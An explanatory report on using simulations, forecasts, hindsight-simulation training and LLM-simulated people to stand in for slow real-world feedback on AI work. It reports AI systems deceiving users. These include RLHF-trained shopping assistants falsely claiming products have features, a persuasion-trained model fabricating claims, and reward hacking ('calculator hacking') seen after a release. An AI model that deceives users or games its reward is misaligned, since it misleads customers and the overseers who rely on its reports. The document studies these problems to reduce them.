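# Simulation, forecasting and fast experiments as substitutes for slow real-world feedback on what AI systems deliver

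## Why not wait and see what an AI's work leads to?

An AI system's principal is the person or body on whose behalf it acts and whose goals it should serve, such as a user with a spreadsheet, a company or a city government. A principal can judge the AI's work on seeing the proposal, or later, once people have put it into practice and its results have begun to show. Outcome feedback is what the principal learns from those real results. For large undertakings this feedback can take years or decades, and researchers in several fields have looked for earlier evidence to use in its place, such as simulations, forecasts, market prices, early measurements, trials and pilots. Any such evidence is a substitute signal. A principal who gives a powerful AI work on that scale, and has asked for the wrong thing, needs to find out while the goal can still be changed.

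People rarely know fully what they want when they ask for it. A family asks its architect for an open kitchen, discovers in the first winter that it dislikes the smell of frying in the living room, and puts in a door. Living with the kitchen taught the family how the design worked and revealed a preference it could not have written into the brief. The correction was easy because the family noticed the smell within a week and a door is a small job. People often learn this way in ordinary life, and they often change their goals as well as their methods.

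Waiting for results fails when they arrive after the principal has spent the money, signed the contracts and closed off the alternatives. The lesson may still help someone else, or help the principal next time, but some decisions are made only once.

### A city redesigns its schools

Suppose a city asks an AI to redesign its schools to raise test scores, but ultimately cares whether pupils grow up to find decent work, stay healthy and get on with other people. The AI's plan looks promising, and the council adopts it, converting 10% of schools a year. The reform has therefore reached 10*t*% of schools by the end of year *t*, and all of them by the end of year 10.

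Adult outcomes take longer to observe. A child who enters a reformed school at six, on the first day of year 1, turns 25 at the end of year 19, nine years after the last school has converted. A pupil who is fifteen at the start turns 25 at the end of year 10, just as the roll-out finishes, but has spent only three years under the reform. The first adult results are therefore less informative, because they come from the people whom the reform affected least.

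If the city had a reliable signal at the end of year 2, when the reform had reached 20% of schools, the council could still drop the plan, amend it or continue with more confidence for the other 80%. If the same signal came at the end of year 5, the council could still change the plan for half the schools. By the end of year 10, the reform would have reached all of them.

The gap is wider if one counts schooling instead of schools. By the end of year 2, one tenth of the city's schools has had two years of the reform and another tenth has had one, equivalent to 0.3 years of schooling for the whole city. By the end of year 19, the total is 14.5 years. A council can convert a school back to the old timetable, but it can't redo the schooling of pupils who have already passed through it.

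All of this holds only if the signal is sound. A misleading signal in year 2 could lead the council to abandon a good reform, or to persist with a bad one more firmly than it would have with no signal.

### Work that a computer can check in a day

Plenty of AI work doesn't have this delay. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof by one of its models of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture holds that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst one. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and had a machine-checked version the next day, according to a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*).

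The check relies on Lean, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes as a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. A person, or now often an AI, rewrites the argument as a formal proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that this means reducing every line to steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. Nobody has to find the argument persuasive or trust its author.

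Checking a mathematical proof used to take much longer. Quanta Magazine gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who announced a proof in 2013 that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, the repaired argument grew past 500 pages, and it was formally verified only in November 2026. By then checking had become fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took 11 days in September to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and two months later its researchers reported that it could be done in 30 hours. The translation into formal code can also go wrong. In May 2026, a paper from Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but its code turned out to be full of errors. Experts can find such errors by reading the code, without waiting decades for real-world results.

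Even in mathematics, the quick check covers only part of what people want from a result, since a theorem can be proved years before it becomes useful. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. The same release included a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how slow certain computations must be, on which hundreds of papers had relied. The disproof is machine-checked too, but 杨 notes that finding the faster algorithms and putting them to use will take much more research.

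No program can check the school plan for gaps the way Lean checks a proof, because no chain of elementary steps leads from a new timetable to a good life at 25.

### Why decisions may outrun their results

Slow feedback is a more pressing problem when AI is developing quickly. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3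 or 3 times.

The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimated that the index has recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

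METR measured models, but nobody has measured how many long-lived decisions principals are handing to them, so the step from faster models to faster decisions is an inference. It is a modest one, since better and cheaper proposals make it tempting to adopt more of them. If a city adopts one AI-designed reform of this weight every four years, and each takes twenty years to show its results, five reforms will be in force at any time whose results nobody has seen. At twice that pace, there would be ten. When the lessons do come, they will also concern AI systems that went out of use long before.

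Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Those are the tasks on which a principal least needs feedback about outcomes. If AI is improving fastest where checking is quick, the number of ambitious plans may grow well before anyone gets better at telling which of them are good.

Testing can hold progress back even inside an AI company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that for capabilities to advance twice as fast, researchers must work much more than twice as fast, because they also need computing power to try out their ideas, and faster thinking does not supply it. In her deliberately simple model, labour and computing power for experiments count equally, and the rate at which researchers find improvements grows with the square root of their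 labour. Finding improvements two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Her final estimate is that researchers must work about ten times as fast, which she calls very uncertain. If something like this is right, a tenfold gain in thinking roughly doubles progress. AI companies can also buy more computing power to run more experiments, while a city that wants to know how its pupils turn out at 25 cannot buy a faster result.

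### The parts of the delay

The twenty years in "It takes twenty years to find out" include several kinds of waiting. The table below splits the delay for a first group of six-year-olds, using illustrative lengths.

| Part of the delay | In the school example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | The city trains teachers and prepares the first schools | 1 year |
| Exposure | Pupils attend reformed schools from six to eighteen | 12 years |
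| Time for the effect to appear | Former pupils go from eighteen to 25 | 7 years |
| Measurement | Researchers trace them, collect records and analyse the data | 1 year |
| Decision | The council studies the findings, argues and votes | 1 year |

It takes 22 years in total to get from the council's first approval to a decision based on adult outcomes. An AI that did all the measurement overnight would save one of those years, less than 5%. By contrast, when a company changes the wording on its website, exposure lasts seconds and the figures are ready the same day, so the longest part may well be the meeting at which managers decide what to do. AI can shorten some parts far more than others, so the time a faster method saves depends on which part takes longest.

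### What will happen, what the decision will cause, and who will be glad of it

A principal who asks "how will this turn out?" is asking three questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Suppose 25-year-olds in the city earn 30,000 a year on average, and forecasters correctly predict that this will rise to 36,000 by year 19. The rise doesn't show that the school reform did any good, because pay may have risen everywhere. If the average would have reached 35,000 without the reform, the reform caused a gain of 1,000, a sixth of the rise. The difference between what happens with an intervention and what would have happened without it is called the treatment effect. Forecasters can predict future earnings very accurately and still have no idea of the treatment effect, which nobody can observe directly because the same city can't both reform its schools and leave them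 unreformed.

Whether the principal will endorse the result is a further question. Suppose the extra 1,000 is real, but came about because the reform prepared pupils for jobs found mainly in the capital, and they moved there. Some councillors see that the town's former pupils earn more but that fewer of them still live there, and conclude that they never wanted this. A correct forecast of earnings and a correct estimate of the reform's effect on earnings would not have included that reaction. To foresee it, someone would have had to show the councillors a fuller picture of the result and ask what they thought of it.

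### The substitutes, and what a useful one must do

Several kinds of evidence can come before the real outcome:

- A simulation is a model that its users run forward to see what might follow from an action; in some, language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language) play the part of people.
- A digital twin is a computer model of one particular thing, such as a machine, a city or a patient, which its operators feed with data about that thing.
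- A forecast is a probability or a figure that a person or an AI attaches to a future event.
- In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on an outcome and the organiser cancels the bets unless a stated decision goes ahead.
- A surrogate outcome is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome that matters more, as reading at seven might stand in for earnings at 25.
- In a randomised trial, researchers assign an intervention by chance, so that they can put differences in results down to it.
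- A pilot is a small-scale version of a measure, which the principal runs before deciding on the full one.

A substitute signal is useful only if it arrives before anyone commits to the decision, matches the real outcome, shows what the decision causes, and gives the principal something they can judge.

The first requirement matters because every year of waiting commits another tenth of the schools. Matching is harder to secure. The city could look at test scores in year 2, but it told the AI to raise those scores, and a plan that drills pupils in test questions will raise them quickly whether or not it helps the adults those pupils become. Without the causal requirement, the council could credit the reform with what head teachers did. If the first schools to convert are volunteers with energetic head teachers, they will probably outperform the rest under any timetable. Finally, a councillor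 who reads that a composite index of wellbeing rises by 0.3 learns very little about whether the town would like the result. An accurate account of how former pupils live at 25 would make that easier to judge.

These requirements conflict. Testing the pupils at fifteen gives a better indication of how they will do as adults than testing them at eight, but it means waiting seven more years.

*Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (2025), a proposal by OpenAI safety researcher Adam Kalai, shows how far a single method can go towards meeting all four. Kalai suggests testing the procedure that produces an AI instead of one finished AI. Researchers would run the procedure in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and a small program that defines failure. The advantage is time, because "in a simulation, you can run things out", which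 is often impossible in the real world. Researchers can also run the same environment with and without the AI to see what difference the AI causes.

The proposal's weakest point, as Kalai acknowledges, is matching the simulations to the real world. A procedure that fails in 1% of environments would get through 300 independent ones without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so passing all 300 is fair evidence of a failure rate below 1%. But that guarantee covers only further environments drawn from the same distribution, and the researchers have to hope that the real world is a plausible draw from it. Kalai therefore proposes using a broad range of simulations, arguing that a single careful model of reality gives no guarantee if it is wrong.

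Somebody has to write the program that defines failure before the simulation can count failures. That is feasible for a disaster everyone would recognise, such as an AI seizing control. It is much less feasible for an outcome like the half-emptied town, because the councillors could not have named their objection until they saw the result.

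## Can an AI be trained on simulated consequences instead of first impressions?

The councillors could judge the half-emptied town once they saw it, though they could not have described their objection beforehand. Some researchers want to train AI systems on judgements like this. They simulate what follows from an AI's advice, show someone the result, and only then ask whether the advice was good.

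In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training method, people compare a language model's answers before the consequences are known, and developers train the model to produce more of what those people preferred. This works when evaluators can check an answer on the spot. But the value of advice about a job, a purchase or a school system depends on what happens to whoever follows it, so evaluators have to guess how good the advice is.

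*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI's own words distort this guess. An assistant that makes a television sound better than it is raises the evaluator's hopes and so gets a higher rating, and training then reinforces the exaggeration. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

### Rating the advice after the result

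Liang and colleagues call their alternative Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. With a shopping assistant it runs like this:

1. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) asks which of three models to buy, and the assistant answers.
2. The customer decides on the strength of that answer. In training, a language model plays the customer.
3. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next given a situation and an action, supplies the result. Perhaps the television turns out not to have 8K.
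4. An evaluator who has both the conversation and the result compares this service with another shop's and picks the better one.
5. The developers train the assistant towards the conversations that evaluators picked.

RLHF leaves out the simulated result, so the evaluator has to imagine it.

The method's theory defines a person's utility as the sum of the rewards *r* they get at each later step: *U* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The foresight value is the *U* that the person expects, given what they believe after talking to the assistant. The hindsight value is the *U* expected under the world model. An assistant can raise the foresight value just by changing the person's beliefs.

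Suppose a shop has only one television, and it doesn't have 8K. A purchase scores +1 if it meets the customer's need and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing scores 0. The customer believes whatever the assistant says.

| | Assistant admits there is no 8K; customer buys nothing | Assistant claims there is 8K; customer buys |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight value | 0 | +1 |
| Hindsight value, accurate world model | 0 | −1 |
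| Hindsight value, world model gives a 30% chance of 8K | 0 | −0.4 |
| Hindsight value, world model gives a 70% chance of 8K | 0 | +0.4 |

The false claim earns a point under RLHF but loses one with an accurate world model. It still loses when the world model is somewhat wrong, because sales talk cannot change the −0.4. Liang and colleagues conclude that the AI has no incentive to distort the prediction, even when it is inaccurate.

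But the last row shows that the false claim is rewarded again when the world model is badly wrong about the television. The assistant's words still can't change the predicted result of a purchase, but they can steer the customer toward whichever purchase the world model overrates. Hindsight simulation therefore removes the reward for creating false hopes, but the assistant can still be rewarded for exploiting the simulator's mistakes.

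The argument depends on the simulation ignoring what the AI told the user. If the world model treats the false claim about 8K as true, the simulated television will have 8K and the claim will earn as much reward as it did under RLHF. For a world model built on a language model, Liang and colleagues' remedy is to leave the conversation out of its prompt.

That is easy in a shop, where the assistant describes televisions that somebody else made. It is harder with the school reform. The city could keep the AI's glowing covering letter from the simulator, but the simulator would still have to read the plan, which the AI also wrote.

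Liang and colleagues also show how an evaluator's maximum error shrinks as they see further ahead. If the evaluator sees *N* steps of the future, the estimated difference between two courses of action can be wrong by at most γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min)/(1 − γ), where *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in a single step. Suppose each year under a school plan scores between 0 and 1 and counts 95% as much as the year before (γ = 0.95), so that a plan can score at most 20 points in total. An evaluator who sees two years ahead could misjudge the difference between two plans by up to about 17 points, which falls to about 7 if they see nineteen years ahead. These worst cases assume that the evaluator sees the future accurately, so errors in the simulation would add to them.

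### Tests with shoppers

Liang and colleagues tried the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. In each scenario the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see a table of these features. Two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, were the assistants, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B was both the evaluator and the world model. The training used no human feedback.

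The researchers scored true utility as −1 for an option that failed the user's requirement and 0 for no purchase. If the option met the requirement, its score was the lowest price that would have met it divided by the price the user paid. In the shopping setting, one version of RLHF raised Llama-2-7B's satisfaction rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, the rating was 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. When the researchers used the assistant's own, weaker model as the world model, true utility was still 0.12. So the method still worked with a less accurate simulator, at least where the simulator's task was little more than identifying whether a product had a feature.

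They then recruited 200 people online and gave each a single shopping task with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants questioned the chatbot, which replied with answers generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service. After that, buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used as a measure of regret.

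| | Trained with RLHF | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at ratings from the end of the conversation would have seen no meaningful difference between the two assistants and might have shipped the worse one. Those early ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight version but not for the RLHF version, so honest advice also made customers' first impressions more informative.

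*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up study by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), helps to explain what RLHF had done to these assistants. When a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the product table left the feature unspecified, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated what the models treated as true from the probabilities they gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had made the models much less likely to report the truth, but not much worse at recognizing it. A different reward might therefore fix the problem, but more knowledge would not.

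Simulating a person doesn't help if the reward still depends on that person's impressions. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a model earned its reward by shifting a simulated listener's beliefs. In one test with a stubborn listener, the model's fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Like foresight value, the simulation covered the listener's beliefs but not their later consequences.

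### What made the shopping test easy

In the user study, the correct answer was listed in a table. Participants knew in advance that they wanted a television with 8K, and they found out whether they had chosen one a moment after deciding. A typical session lasted about five minutes. Because participants saw the product's real features, the study tested whether hindsight training produces a better shopping assistant. It did not test whether anyone can simulate a distant result accurately enough to train on.

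The simulated evaluators also had an easy task. Liang and colleagues compared them with people in ten scenarios, and the evaluators picked the same shop as the human majority every time. Predicting which of two chatbots a customer will prefer is much easier than predicting how a town will feel about its schools.

Even in the shop, an evaluator who saw the result sometimes missed bad advice. In one case a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained assistant mentioned only the $950 one, which the customer bought. The result looked fine because the dishwasher met the requirement, but the customer had overpaid by $180. The evaluator saw how the chosen product turned out and learned nothing about the others. A council that watched a simulated film of its reformed schools would have the same problem unless it also saw the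 city without the reform.

Real advice often has effects that take longer to show and no table lists. In experiments reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked to AI systems that either sought a relationship with them or avoided one. The relationship-seeking version lifted people's mood by about 2.5 percentage points more in the moment. That advantage shrank from session to session, and after a month the researchers found no benefit on scales of wellbeing, loneliness, anxiety and social connection. Training an AI on this result in advance would have required a world model that predicted the novelty would wear off.

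Developers could wait for the month to pass and use the real result. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that AI companies offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. They explain that companies rarely do this because ratings at the end of a reply are easy to collect in bulk, while later outcomes need follow-up and are noisy. If someone feels better after forty conversations, it is hard to tell which reply was responsible. Simulation would supply plenty of outcomes quickly, but they couldn't be checked until the real ones arrived.

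### Simulating chains of social events

Public policy needs a much larger simulation than a shop does. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds one out of language models. Given a question and an AI's draft answer, a model lists events that might follow if somebody acted on the answer, then events that might follow from those, and so on. It labels each event with a likelihood and a severity (low, medium or high) and a timescale (days, months or years). The search stops at a set depth, or when all the remaining events are unlikely.

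The system then ranks the events, identifies groups of people the most important ones would affect, and has a model predict how each group would react. For the school plan, one chain might run from higher test scores to fewer music lessons to music teachers leaving the city, and the model might predict the reactions of parents who can't afford private tuition. The AI revises its answer based on these reactions. The researchers then retrain the AI to prefer the revised answers, so that it can produce similar ones without running the simulation.

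Sun and colleagues tested the method on 100 prompts they assembled about indirect harm, meaning requests that look harmless but could turn out badly if someone acted on the answer. The method improved detection of such harm by more than 20% over other approaches. On three existing sets of safety prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, its answers won 92%, 76% and 54% of comparisons against those from a method in which several models debate each other. The advantage remained after retraining, though with more ties.

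GPT-4o judged which answer sounded safer, and nobody acted on any of the answers. The 100 prompts have a similar weakness. One language model wrote them, another proposed what might go wrong, and human annotators checked that the proposed harms made sense. The labels therefore record the consequences that people and language models find plausible, which may not be the ones that occur.

Sun and colleagues compared their projected events with history in only one case. They described what Volkswagen did, without names or dates: a car maker wants software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine during the test. The first draft offered technical help. The simulation predicted an official investigation and a public outcry, and the revised answer advised strongly against the idea. But the scandal broke in 2015, and a model trained on years of news about it could reproduce the events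 without the names. To show that the simulator can predict, someone would have to record its projections for many cases whose outcomes aren't yet known and later compare them with what happened.

The researchers' own inspection of the event chains gives some reason for caution. Of the errors they noticed, 72% were causal, meaning one event did not properly follow from another. A good simulation also did not guarantee a good answer. When asked how long a getaway driver should wait during a robbery, the system identified the people who would suffer, but its revised reply still recommended keeping the wait as short as possible.

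The system also violates the condition that protects hindsight simulation. Its event model starts from the AI's full answer, so an optimistic description of the answer's effects could make the projected events look better. The danger is smaller than in RLHF, because the retraining copies revised answers and does not directly reward the answer with the most favorable forecast. A developer who did reward favorable forecasts would bring back the incentive that Liang and colleagues tried to remove.

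In 2026 several groups simulated consequences in narrower settings, where bad results are easier to define. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes a simulator for strategies that exploit loopholes in regulations. The paper reports that people and language models judge social consequences inconsistently when asked directly, so the simulator uses rules set in advance and reduces free-form strategies to a fixed list of actions. Fixed rules make the rewards much more consistent, but they can also produce the same errors every time.

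*JANUS* (2026) simulates AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, and trains a model to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent will do something unsafe. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects 455 pairs of an innocent-sounding question and a picture that together imply a hidden danger. The best of thirteen models, Gemini 3 Pro, missed the danger in 29.7% of cases, but in only 3.5% when the researchers rewrote the questions to show bad intent. The 29.7% overstates how often such a model would fail on ordinary questions, because the researchers had kept cases that leading models got wrong. Training on consequences cut the failures of a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 67.5% to 5.7%, so models can learn to look one step ahead, although hazards in a picture are much more immediate than the effects of a timetable on someone's life at 25.

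Simulation can also help users make decisions without retraining the AI. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that an AI agent show its user several possible futures before the user approves a step. A traveller about to accept a one-hour connection would see a 30% risk from delays, alongside a later flight that costs $50 more and avoids that risk. The paper presents this as a design idea without testing it in an experiment, and warns that futures written by language models may be too optimistic.

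### Testing the training method in many worlds

Liang, Sun and their colleagues use simulation to train a model. Kalai proposes running a training procedure in many simulated environments to test whether the procedure can be trusted, and hindsight training would be a natural candidate for such a test. Researchers could write worlds in which they know the true result of every decision, run the whole training procedure in each, and count how often the resulting assistant leaves the simulated people worse off. They could include a faulty world model in some of the worlds to measure how large its errors can grow before the method fails.

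Kalai compares a training procedure to DNA because it is code that people write, and the finished model grows from it in a particular environment. One attraction of focusing on the procedure is that a highly capable finished model may be very hard to evaluate directly. Another is that researchers have to turn a vague rule, such as a ban on taking control, into a program that detects violations.

Lowering the tolerated failure rate from one world in a hundred to one in a thousand raises the number of worlds needed from 300 to about 3,000. Liang and colleagues needed one or two days for each round of fine-tuning, with small models that fit on a single graphics processor. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take one processor between eight and sixteen years. Kalai's worlds would take far more computing time, because the model starts from scratch in each. Kalai proposed the idea in a short talk in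 2025, with no experiment, and said that simulators might prove too strict or too simple and that developers would still have to agree to use the method.

OpenAI has since tested a more modest kind of simulation by comparing its predictions with real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these replies, and measured again in real use after the release. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

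That figure makes the method look slightly better than it is, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more useful where rates changed, coming closer than that assumption for eight of the eleven kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

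The worst prediction was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later counted 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users asked mattered less. The researchers could identify the cause because they had the real figures soon after the release. Their simulation covered only a single reply from a model, not what users did with it.

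## How well do AI models of people predict what real people do?

A simulation of a school reform has to include people as well as the AI's reply, because the results depend on whether parents accept or fight the new timetable and whether pupils work harder or stay at home. Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate these people. Nobody can check a simulation of a six-year-old pupil at age 25 against the real person for another nineteen years, but researchers can already ask real and simulated people the same questions and compare their answers.

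### Asking a language model to answer as somebody else

The basic method is to prompt a language model with a description of a person and a survey question, and ask how that person would answer. The description, called a persona, may be a few demographic facts (a 41-year-old nurse with two children and moderate politics) or as long as the transcript of a two-hour interview. To simulate a population, researchers write many personas whose mix of ages, incomes and politics matches that of the real population, and collect an answer for each. A persona based on one real person's records is called that person's digital twin.

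Running the survey like a randomised trial gives a predicted treatment effect. Half the simulated parents read about the present school day and half about the new timetable, and all of them rate what they read from 1 to 7. The predicted effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings.

A model can correctly predict the effect of a change while getting people's average and individual answers wrong, so all three need separate tests. Suppose four real parents would rate the new timetable 2, 4, 4 and 6, an average of 4, and would give the old one an average of 3. A model predicts that every parent would rate the new timetable 5 and the old one 4. It overestimates both averages by a point, but the errors cancel, so its predicted effect of one point is right. Its identical answers also don't show that one of the four parents strongly dislikes the plan.

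### Average answers

For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 1,784 Americans who had earlier answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers created a "digital twin" of each person by putting those earlier answers into a prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then asked the twins and the people the same new questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including willingness to share an article on social media and likelihood of applying for a job.

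The twins' average answer missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread). Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as precise as asking ten people. A council that asks a thousand parents instead of ten cuts the random error in its average to a tenth. Asking a thousand twins instead of ten gains much less, because they all run on the same model and share its biases.

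Models do better at telling popular statements from unpopular ones. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reanalysed the same studies and found a correlation of 0.78 between the model's average answers to 133 questions and people's average answers.

An average can hide disagreement between groups, and giving models personas only partly helps them predict it. In the experiments in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), models with personas predicted best on questions that divided people, while models without personas did best where most people agreed. That is encouraging for predicting responses to contested reforms. But *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) compared pairs of social groups on opinion polls, moral dilemmas and ratings of websites, and found that the pairs that disagreed most in reality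 were mostly not the ones furthest apart in the models' answers. A simulated survey could therefore correctly predict a city's overall support for a timetable but be wrong about which neighbourhoods oppose it.

### The effect of an intervention

Simulated people have done better at predicting experimental effects. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The original researchers had all registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick the outcomes that happened to look good. Ashokkumar's team had GPT-4 answer as participants who had read each version of the material. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language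 Models*, an earlier version of the work by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. Memorized results are unlikely to explain this, because correlations stayed high for experiments that had not been published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended.

However, the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the study. This matters little to someone choosing between two leaflets, because halving every prediction leaves the order unchanged. It does matter to a council weighing an effect against its price, and to researchers planning a trial. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so researchers who plan around an effect twice as large as the real one will recruit a quarter of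 the people they need.

The team also had the model predict 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions at once. Correlations were lower there, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. According to Bickley, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, so their errors must partly differ.

Field experiments record what people do in ordinary life, which is closer to what a city needs to know than what people say in a survey experiment shortly after reading something. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, collected 276 field experiments from papers that leading economics journals published between 2000 and 2024, on subjects such as discrimination by employers and incentives for pupils. For each of 1,261 conclusions from these experiments,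 one language model wrote two false alternatives. For example, if a paper had found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that they increase it and that there is no relationship. A second model read how the experiment worked and tried to pick the true conclusion from the three.

The model chose correctly 78% of the time, where blind guessing would score 33%. This tested only whether it could predict the direction of a result, because Chen and colleagues had removed figures from the conclusions. They also asked each question several times and found that the errors were consistent, which is more worrying than their number. The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. A council that asked a question ten times and got the same answer might therefore think the answer was reliable, but on almost a fifth of such questions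 the model would be repeating the same mistake. The model struggled most with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which a reform of a city's schools would almost certainly involve.

Training models further on data from real experiments improves their predictions of what people do. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues assembled SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and trained existing models on it (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). For studies not included in its training, the best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely than those of the model it started from.

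Another problem concerns the causal requirement, and more data may not fix it. A change to a prompt, unlike random assignment in a real trial, can alter more than the researcher intended. Zhang and Ma (2026) explain in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* that a prompt giving a person's age as 65 may also change what the model assumes about retirement, health and income. Similarly, the words "a school that starts at half past nine" might lead the model to answer as if the district were wealthier, and the predicted effect would then combine the effects of the later start and the wealth.

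### One person's answer

Peng and colleagues score individual answers by dividing the average gap between a twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins and people for each outcome, which is high only if people who give higher answers tend to have twins that give higher answers.

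| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model given no information about the person, and random answers score 0.629. The difference in accuracy between using 14 facts about a person and using 500 of their answers is too small to distinguish from chance. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but only to about 0.2. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1.

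A model can score high on accuracy without telling people apart, because most people answer most questions near the average. In the example of the four parents, a model that answered 4 for each of them would score 0.83. Ahn and colleagues therefore subtracted the average human answer to each question and measured how much of the remaining variation between people the twins explained, which was 3.05%. Even a perfect twin could explain only about 53.6% of that variation, because people give different answers on different days. This estimate is based on how consistently the same group had answered other questions twice.

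The 3% is small but not due to chance. When Ahn and colleagues shuffled the twins among the participants 10,000 times, the best shuffle explained only 0.028%. The most detailed personas with the best prompt raised the 3% only to 4.44%. In the researchers' revised analysis of four datasets, a rule that ignores the individual and predicts the average answer of the other participants was more accurate than the models in all four.

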